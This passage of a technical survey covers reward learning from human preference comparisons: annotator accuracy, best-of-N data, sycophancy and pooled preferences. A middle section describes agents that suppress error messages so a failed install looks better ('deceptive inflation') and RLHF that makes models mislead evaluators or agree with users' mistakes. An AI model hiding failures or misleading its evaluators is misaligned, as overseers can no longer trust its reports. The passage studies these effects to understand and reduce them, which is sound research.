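Sun and Shen propose that reward models should aim for order consistency, which means ranking any two responses in the same order as the true reward. They assume that annotators pick the better response with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and that this probability rises with the gap in reward. The Bradley–Terry model is one example that fits this assumption. The observer doesn't need to know how quickly the probability rises.

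Since nobody observes the true reward, the model learns to agree with the annotators' marks instead. Sun and Shen prove a bound that connects agreement to correct rankings. It says that the model ranks at least

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of all pairs correctly, under two conditions. The model must disagree with at most a share δε of the marks, where ε is below 0.15. And on all but a share κ of pairs, the annotators' accuracy must be at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. If ε and δ are both 0.05, for example, the model must match 99.75% of the marks and annotators must usually be at least 97% accurate. The bound then guarantees that 75% of pairs are in the right order, minus κ.

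Annotators make too many errors for this guarantee to help. If they make random errors on 5% of pairs, even the true reward can match only 95% of their choices. Even with the best choice of ε and δ, the guaranteed share of correct rankings is then below 11%, less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The reasoning behind maximum score gives a more useful guarantee. If annotators pick the better response in a pair with probability ξ, a model that reverses the pair agrees with them less often on that pair, by ξ − (1 − ξ) = 2ξ − 1. Suppose ξ is at least 0.75 on every pair, so each reversal lowers agreement on that pair by at least 0.5. A model whose overall agreement is within one percentage point of the best possible can then reverse at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of pairs. The bound applies even if accuracy does not rise with the gap, as long as the median condition holds and accuracy stays a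 fixed distance above one half. On near-ties, where ξ is close to 0.5, a model could reverse many pairs and lose almost no agreement.

Counts of agreements are hard to optimise, so Sun and Shen train their models either with the usual Bradley–Terry fit or as a classifier that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison. They use the classifier's log-odds of a win as the reward.

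A response's chance of winning depends on its opponents as well as its quality, so this method relies on accuracy rising with the gap. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, with all three pairs equally common:

- A beats B 55% of the time.
- A beats C 55% of the time.
- B beats C 95% of the time.

The better response in each pair wins more than half the time, so the median condition holds. But A wins only 55% of its comparisons, while B wins 70%, so the classifier wrongly puts B first. A Bradley–Terry fit does too, because it also ranks by total wins when all pairs are equally common. Counting agreements would put A first. Sun and Shen's assumption rules out this example, because the gap between A and C is wider than the gap between B and C, so annotators should find A and C easier to compare.

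Sun and Shen compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and two datasets of prompts about being helpful and harmless. An existing reward model served as the true reward, and simulated annotators used its scores to compare responses, with logistic errors. Sun and Shen judged each learned reward by the quality of the response it scored highest out of 500.

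With the same number of comparisons, the classifier generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, and it lost less quality as the simulated error rate rose from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A wrong link function can't explain why it did worse at higher error rates, because the simulated errors followed the logistic curve exactly. For the same reason, the experiments don't show how well either method works when annotators' accuracy follows some other pattern.

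### Learning relative sizes with an unknown link

Kallus makes more use of the win frequencies. He assumes that the win rate increases with the gap in reward along a curve of unknown shape, and that this curve is the same for every prompt and every pair. Equal win rates therefore mean equal gaps in reward.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The reward gap between A and B must then equal the gap between B and C, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. If A beats C 80% of the time, then an 80% win rate on any other prompt also means a gap twice the one between A and B. With enough different responses, such chains of comparisons determine all the gaps up to a common scale, even when the reward is a flexible network.

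Order consistency is closer to the median condition. It produces an order, and its goal of matching the marks still makes sense when annotators' accuracy varies arbitrarily between pairs, as long as it stays above one half. Kallus needs the common curve to recover relative sizes. He assumes less than the median condition in one respect, because the curve doesn't have to equal one half at a gap of zero. But both his assumption and Sun and Shen's fail if annotators judge a response's clarity more reliably than its accuracy, even if they are better than random at both.

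Kallus searches directly for the policy whose implied rewards best explain the annotators' choices, without fitting a reward model first. The formula for the best policy can be inverted, so any candidate policy implies a reward for each response, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the unknown curve absorbs the scale. DPO works the same way but assumes that the curve is logistic.

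Kallus develops three versions of this search, which he calls semiparametric preference optimisation.

Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that it converges to the best policy but does not establish how fast. The likelihood can change abruptly from one policy to the next, which makes the search hard.

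Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by measuring how often responses win at each implied gap. Small errors in this estimate have little effect on the policy, because the error bound depends only on their square. The method doesn't require the curve to increase, so a reward and its opposite fit the comparisons equally well. A separate step picks the sign under which higher rewards go with more wins. The perverse editor raised the same problem, and the solution here also assumes that annotators do better than chance.

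Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares pairs with other pairs, so it does not need to estimate the curve. In each comparison, it subtracts the implied reward of the response labelled 0 from that of the response labelled 1. It searches for a policy under which this difference tends to be larger when response 1 won than when it lost. Because RSPO compares these differences with each other, it uses information about their sizes, whereas maximum score uses only their signs.

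When the set of candidate policies is simple enough, the errors of OSPO and RSPO shrink at close to the standard rate of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. With more flexible sets, the errors can shrink much more slowly. In one of Kallus's examples, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many comparisons with OSPO and a trillion times as many with RSPO. The guarantees assume that the best policy is among the candidates, that the optimiser finds the best fit, and that the comparisons cover the responses the original model might produce.

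Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices, using a family of curves that starts with the logistic curve and becomes flatter around zero. On the flattest curve, a response that is better by 1 wins only 56% of the time, while one that is better by 2 wins 94%. Kallus ran the experiment 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 comparisons of ten possible actions.

All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO got worse as the curve became flatter. So did RSPO, because its practical version uses a logistic formula to make the search easier. PSPO stayed roughly level but did worse than OSPO, which was best on every curve.

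Kallus also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts. A reward model supplied the true rewards, and the simulated preference labels followed the same family of curves. DPO again got worse as the curve departed from the logistic, while the new methods were less affected. Among these, RSPO gave more stable results at this scale than OSPO or PSPO. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. In both experiments, the simulated annotators' accuracy depended only on the gap in reward, as the method assumes.

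### Which pairs to show

Developers control which responses annotators see. They often draw both responses from the same model, so the two tend to be similar and may have close rewards. Choices between them provide little information about trade-offs, because the responses lack the large, offsetting differences that made near-ties informative in the editor's case.

Sun and Shen suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the average gap in reward. In a simple bell-curve model with annotators of fixed skill, they calculate that the annotators' accuracy rises from 67% to 78% when the typical gap doubles. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts led to better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt had similar rewards, in which case reward models trained on within-prompt comparisons often didn't help.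 However, the simulated annotators only had to compare two numbers, while a person would have to decide whether a good answer about tax is better than a fair answer about grammar.

Best-of-N comparisons widen the gap between the two responses being compared for a prompt. The language model writes N responses, the annotator picks the best, and the pipeline pairs it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from such pairs when the annotator never makes a mistake.

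The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than a given response. If each individual response is rare, a response at level F is about N × F^(N−1) times as common among the winners as among ordinary draws. The learned reward is the logarithm of this ratio:

learned reward = (N − 1) × ln F + a constant

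This formula always ranks responses correctly, because F rises with the true reward. But the sizes of the gaps between learned rewards depend on N and on which responses the language model tends to write. The gap between a median response and one at the 90th percentile is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. For every N, this gap is about six times the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles, regardless of how the principal values those responses. Best-of-n sampling works equally well with any of these rewards, but training with a fixed penalty would change the policy much more when N is 16. With a fixed budget, N would no longer matter, but the result would still depend on the language model's mix of responses.

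When the rejected response comes from the same N responses as the chosen one, the chosen one is always better. A flexible network could then keep improving its fit indefinitely by widening the gaps between scores, so the size of those gaps depends on the limits the developer puts on the network. Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned reward approaches the reward learned from the simpler designs as N grows.

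A larger N makes each comparison more decisive but reduces the variety of comparisons in the data. If draft quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 16 drafts differ by 3.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random drafts. Near-ties therefore become rare, and the median condition relies on them to identify the weights.

Pukdee and colleagues found that the best N depends on how many comparisons are available. In a simulation, larger values worked better with little data, but from about 8,000 comparisons N = 2 did at least as well. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many responses. In that setting, N = 2 eventually matched larger values but never beat them.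 They recommend a large N when annotators' time is scarce and a small N when comparisons are cheap.

They also recommend changing which responses the language model writes. The gap in learned reward between two responses grows with the share of responses whose quality falls between them. A developer can therefore include more mediocre answers to teach a reward model to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones. In their safety experiment, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

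Developers can also choose each question in light of earlier answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For example, someone might show a robot how to carry coffee while keeping it away from a laptop, but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The method uses the demonstrations to identify features that the person taught poorly, and discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about those features' weights. It then picks the pairs of movements whose comparison should reduce uncertainty the most.

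In simulations, the resulting behaviour earned more reward than with standard active learning: 13% more after five questions and 11% more after ten. The largest improvement was 31%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the method also recovered the reward better than the standard approach. Telling people which feature to focus on helped further and made the questions easier to answer.

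However, focusing on one feature eventually limited what the robot could learn. In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues explain that answers to questions about one feature carry no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the feature.

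The same would happen with the editor. At x = (1, −1), an editor who thinks only about accuracy will pick A, which shows that accuracy is good. An editor who judges the drafts as a whole will also usually pick A, but that choice shows that accuracy has more weight than clarity. Learning the ratio of the weights requires overall judgments like the second editor's. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns more about the neglected features.

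## When annotators are reliably wrong

The median condition can fail even when annotators are accurate on average, because all their errors may fall on one kind of pair. To test the condition, a researcher needs a way to tell which response is better without relying on the annotators, and a separate error count for each type of question, but few studies have both.

### Questions with known answers

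*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) examines 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people see two models' replies to their question and vote for the better one. For 2,143 maths questions, two AI graders agreed on whether each reply was correct. In 23% of these questions, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. They went wrong on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

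Jung and colleagues give no separate accuracy figure for those calculations, so the median condition may or may not hold for them. If those calculations made up 30% of the pairs and voters were right on only 40% of them, 89% accuracy on the rest would still give 74% overall. Some voters may also have noticed the error and preferred the clearer explanation anyway. When both replies were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, which suggests style matters to them.

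*SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, then reviewed 133 of the votes and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% wrong. Here too, these percentages don't show whether the wrong votes had something in common.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a situation in which physicians usually chose the wrong answer. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, and only 35% of the time if it had one. These estimates are imprecise, since even for all wrong advice together the 95% interval runs from 51% to 78%. The physicians were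 also answering questions, not labelling training data. Still, an annotator who trusts citations could make the same mistake when comparing two replies.

Crowd annotators can also misjudge tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd annotator thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. But one mistaken annotator is not a majority, so the median condition could still hold for these replies.

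### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when the user is wrong. People often like it. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

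Preferring a reply that agrees with the user is a mistake only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorts annotators' choices by whether the user's claim was valid. It uses an AI grader to score how much each reply agreed with the user. The table shows how often annotators preferred the reply that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

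| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where agreeable replies did best when the user's moral claim was invalid. If the less agreeable reply was usually better in those comparisons, the median condition fails for many of them. But agreeable replies may have been better in other ways, such as clarity.

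The difference between datasets suggests that the error depends on who judges and what they are asked to do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share the misconception. In Chatbot Arena, the same person does both. HH-RLHF fits the conjecture less well. Its crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests, yet they showed little preference for replies that agreed with invalid moral claims.

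### Seeing only part of what happened

Careful annotators can still choose wrongly if they don't see everything an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software while a person reads its log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points, and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the user loses another point, and the log looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

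Suppose that a person who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

| What happened | True value | Value the person expects after reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Visible failure | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one but looks better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person would prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, suppressing errors appears to be worth 4.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for reporting them. Suppressing them is actually worth 3, so an agent trained on this person's choices learns the worse policy. In general, if hiding a failure subtracts an extra r points, the agent learns to suppress errors whenever the person's suspicion is below a threshold of 5/(5 + r),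 which is 83% here.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the person overestimate its results. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to keep the person from underestimating its results. It might, for example, print a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and standard RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy shows at least one of these problems.

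An analyst who knows what the person believes after reading each log can recover more of the person's values, but not differences that cancel out when averaged over those beliefs. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the person's choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. A reward function could therefore give a large bonus for success with errors suppressed and still fit the choices, as long as a penalty for success without suppression balanced it.

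In some other environments, nothing cancels out in this way, so the choices determine the value of every course of events up to a constant. Small mistakes about the person's beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases in which standard RLHF never found the best policy. Modelling the person's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the choices had left the values ambiguous.

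If value is a weighted sum of known outcomes, the analyst only needs to know which outcomes the person expected, as with the doctor who ignored the ECG.

### Answers without a stable preference

An annotator may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

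Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same annotator gave to very similar material. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They also examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and reply were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged 57% of these to be non-attitudes, meaning responses with no real opinion behind them, and 32% to be constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.

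If such answers are noise that favours neither option, they average out and the developer only needs more data, because an annotator who sometimes tosses a coin can still satisfy the median condition.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, these annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They add that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them.

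Noise alone can lower the average rating of harmful prompts, so a lower average doesn't prove that anything else affected the ratings. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 50, even for a prompt that deserves 90. In a comparison between two replies, random answers favour neither side. Wording is a more serious problem if it reliably pushes annotators towards the worse reply.

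Asking people the same question twice shows how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If people pick their usual favourite with a fixed probability p each time, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The figures then correspond to p of about 85% and 71%.

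Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, though. The editor who looks only at accuracy would pass every repeat test, despite being wrong on 15% of pairs.

### What a wrong direction costs

Errors of this kind make the learned weights point in the wrong direction. How much harm this does depends on the options available to the system that uses the weights. If the pairs are evenly spread and the learned weights agree with the true ones on a fraction a of them, the angle between the learned and true weights is θ = 180° × (1 − a), as with the editor who looks only at accuracy.

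Suppose the available options lie on a circle centred on zero. The system picks the option in the direction of the learned weights, and the best option lies in the direction of the true weights. The value of the system's choice is therefore cos θ times the best possible value, where θ is the angle between the two directions.

| Agreement on pairs | Angle between the weights | Share of the best value obtained |
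|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9° | 99% |
| 85% | 27° | 89% |
| 75% | 45° | 71% |
| 67% | 60° | 50% |
| 50% | 90° | 0% |

Small errors in the weights lose little value when the options lie on a circle, because those near the best one are almost as good, but they can lose much more with other sets of options. Suppose a system can add 10 points of accuracy, 12 points of clarity, or any mixture along the straight line between them. With the true weights of 2 and 1, adding accuracy is worth 20 and adding clarity is worth 12. If the system has learned weights of 1.1 and 1, it values them at 11 and 12 and chooses clarity, which gives 60% of the best value. Yet the learned weights give the same ranking as the true ones on 91% of evenly spread pairs.

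### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a system picks the option with the highest learned reward, but a better option was available. The learned reward must have ranked those two options in the wrong order. If the learned reward follows the annotators' majority choices, most annotators would also prefer the worse option. Annotators can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary pairs and still misjudge the options that optimisation selects.

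Suppose 1% of a model's replies contain a persuasive error, and annotators always prefer these to replies without one. If they judge all other pairs correctly, they are right on 98% of randomly drawn pairs. But best-of-n sampling will return a persuasive error whenever any of the n replies contains one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 replies and 63% with 100.

Shapira and colleagues derive the corresponding effect for training with a KL penalty. Consider a prompt in which the user is wrong. Let p be the share of the original model's replies that agree with the user, and assume the rest correct the mistake. With reward r and penalty strength λ, let M_agree and M_correct be the averages of e^(r/λ) in the two groups, and let Z be the average over all replies. Training changes the share of agreeing replies by

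p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct)/Z

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. Under a strong penalty, whether it is larger usually depends mainly on which group has the higher average reward.

Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies are mild and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall. Under Bradley–Terry, if every correction has a reward of 0, the mild replies have a reward of 0.41 and the blatant ones −4.60. The average for agreeing replies is about −0.09, so very gentle training makes agreement slightly less common.

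Stronger training has the opposite effect. At λ = 1, M_agree is 1.35 and M_correct is 1. If half of the original replies agreed with the user, training raises that share to 57%. It almost eliminates the blatant replies but makes the mild ones more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

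An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model could also make human evaluators less accurate. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, with the help of the model's argument. After the model was trained by RLHF with one reward model, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted its answer 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%.

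In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious flaws in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was not given the story. They repeated the experiment with a different reward model from the original study, the full stories and a newer language model. In this run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

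Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. The original result still shows that people can do worse than chance when judging persuasive outputs, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes such outputs common.

### Remedies and what they assume

A developer can start by checking a sample of pairs from each type of question. If annotators pick the better reply only 40% of the time on some type, about 90 checked pairs are enough for a 95% confidence interval that excludes 50%. But the developer has to know which types to check, and annotators who are right more than half the time on a type can still be wrong on particular pairs.

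Removing doubtful pairs can turn a precise but wrong answer into a correct range. Suppose an observer is studying the editor who looks only at accuracy, and discards every pair in which one draft is more accurate but the other is clearer by a larger margin. This removes all of the editor's errors. The remaining pairs imply that accuracy counts at least as much as clarity, which is consistent with the true ratio of 2.

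When a question has a checkable answer, annotators make fewer factual mistakes if they can see it. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw a reference answer beside the two replies. They were instructed to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and politeness only when the replies were otherwise equal. This makes the labels more reliable, but we can't infer from them how much clarity an annotator would give up for accuracy, because the instructions already set that trade-off.

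The developer could learn the weights by showing annotators the reference answer and then asking which reply they prefer overall. The result applies to questions without known answers only if the same weights hold there, and someone still has to measure accuracy on those questions.

Experts may notice errors that other annotators miss, but the developer has to identify who is really an expert. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for a group of local students. Experts can also share blind spots, as the physicians' trust in citations suggests.

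Even accurate experts may not want what the principal wants, so they are more useful for measuring how the replies differ than for deciding how much each difference matters. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for AI systems that process images, partly separates these tasks. For some types of question, its experts first judge whether each answer is correct. Their preference decides the label only if both answers are correct or both are incorrect. Like labels made under the audit instructions, these labels contain no trade-offs between correctness and other qualities.

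Developers can also use AI judges, but the judges' written criteria may contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that they considered likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and trained a small model using criteria that an AI had written for those values. One set of criteria included avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised these values, and 36.9% of the time when they emphasised the opposite.

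Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is λ ln(M_agree/M_correct), or zero if this is negative. This penalty is 0.30 in the example with mild and blatant replies. They prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not test it in training.

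The method requires a way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. If the detector misses subtle agreement, training may favour replies that agree in ways it misses. Even a perfect detector would only keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model.

More generally, the developer needs an accurate model of how people choose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider tasks in which people compare short clips of behaviour. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and two clips each show two steps, with one clip moving towards a goal and the other moving away from it. The usual model adds up the rewards in each clip, gets −2 for both, and predicts that people will have no preference. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people prefer the clip whose actions are closer to optimal.

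Their model predicted people's choices better in a simulated driving-style grid task, and the rewards it inferred led to better policies. The model assumes that people can recognise good actions, which is less likely when they find the task harder. A developer can compare such models by how well they predict choices, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, models that imply opposite preferences can predict the same choices equally well. To check a model of people's errors, the developer therefore needs some cases where they already know what the person wants.

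## Choices pooled from many people

Reward models usually learn from many annotators, and the training data rarely record who made which choice. Even if every annotator satisfies the median condition for their own weights and they share no systematic errors, the majority choices in the pooled data may not match any one annotator's weights.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Pooling can be harmless when there are only two outcomes to trade off. Suppose three equally reliable editors value a point of accuracy at 0.5, 2 and 4 points of clarity. A draft that gains a point of accuracy wins most of the pooled choices as long as it loses less than 2 points of clarity, because at least two editors then favour it. The middle editor's ratio can therefore be recovered from the pooled choices.

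A third outcome can break this pattern. Suppose the editors also care about brevity and have these weights:

| Editor | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three drafts are identical except that A has an extra point of accuracy, B an extra point of clarity, and C an extra point of brevity. The first editor ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If each editor picks the draft they rank higher 90% of the time, then in the pooled choices A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 63% of the time. No weights can produce these majorities, because accuracy would have to count more than clarity, clarity more than brevity, and brevity more than accuracy.

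Finer trade-offs lead to the same contradiction. The pooled majority treats a point of accuracy as worth 1.5 points of clarity, a point of clarity as worth 1.5 points of brevity, and a point of brevity as worth 1.5 points of accuracy. Multiplying these rates makes a point of accuracy worth 3.4 points of accuracy. Maximum score estimation would not reveal this. With pairs spread evenly in all directions, it would return equal weights, which no editor holds, because they are the closest to all three editors' weights.

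An observer can look for such circles in the choice frequencies. If a Bradley–Terry score fits, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, but here they sum to 1.64. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a measure of this type, the triangle curl, which is zero exactly when some Bradley–Terry score fits. A single editor whose reliability varies from pair to pair can also produce a non-zero value, so a non-zero value doesn't prove that annotators disagree.

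*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback as a response to circular preferences. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, without using scores. In the example, that policy publishes each draft a third of the time. The method can work with anonymous comparisons, but it doesn't recover anyone's weights.

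### A weak majority against a strong minority

Pooling can also mislead when the majorities are consistent. Suppose two editors have weights of 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for clarity, and a third has weights of 6 and 1. Their average weights are 2.67 and 1.33, so the ratio of accuracy to clarity is 2. At x = (1, −1), draft A is better by 1 on accuracy and worse by 1 on clarity. Draft B is then better overall by 0.5 for each of the first two editors, but A is better by 5 for the third, and by 1.33 on average. If all three choose perfectly, B still gets two of the three votes, and the ratio recovered from the pooled choices is 0.67.

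Bradley–Terry errors allow some of the third editor's strength of preference to show. The third editor then picks A 99% of the time, while the others pick B only 62% of the time, so A wins 58% of the pooled choices. How much of that strength shows depends on how different the drafts are:

| A's lead in accuracy | Ratio of weights at which the pooled choices switch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
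| 10 | 0.74 |

The logistic curve is almost straight for small differences in value, so averaging the editors' choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their values. For large differences the curve is flat, so each editor counts as one vote, however strong their preference. Each of the three editors follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but no single set of weights fits their pooled choices.

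*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred from pooled choices. In its main example, people choose between a lottery and a sure payment. Each person has their own value for the lottery and makes errors with a median of zero, so they take the payment more often than not if it exceeds that value. But when choices are pooled, the option most people prefer may not be the one chosen most often. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the payment and choose it 55% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer the lottery and choose the payment 10% of the time. Only 37% of all choices are then for the payment.

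The majority of pooled choices is reliable under stronger assumptions. If people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, and their errors are symmetric and unrelated to those values, most choices go to the payment exactly when it exceeds the average value.

The same argument applies to the editors. If their weights are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a bell curve, and their errors meet the same conditions, the pooled choices satisfy the median condition for the average weights. Manski's theorem can then be used to recover the direction of those weights. The editors in the last example don't meet the symmetry requirement, because two have the same weights and the third has very different ones. A circle of majorities would show that the assumptions are false, but they could also be false when the record is consistent.

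Linking choices to individuals allows much stronger tests. O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 424 experiments in which people both chose between options and stated how much they valued them. Using only the pooled shares and the symmetry assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in 12% of the experiments. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and assumed bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments.

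### What standard reward training learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its main example, the developer of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else.

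Suppose that when the information is shown, 80% of users lose 1 unit of value each and the other 20% gain 20 each. The average user gains 3.2, but 80% of the choices are against showing it. If the minority gained only 2 each, the average user would lose 0.4, but error-free choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

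They also prove that when every pair of options is equally common and the reward model can give each option any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. This matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Otherwise, the two rankings can differ even when every pairwise majority agrees with the averages, because a large majority adds more to the Borda count than a narrow one. Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences under this rule.

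Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this can favour options that few people value highly. In one example, three equally common types of user rate summaries:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

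The medium summary has the lowest average, but with Bradley–Terry errors it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it ranks first.

The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. In another of their examples, one response has the highest average reward, but raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% puts a different response first. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

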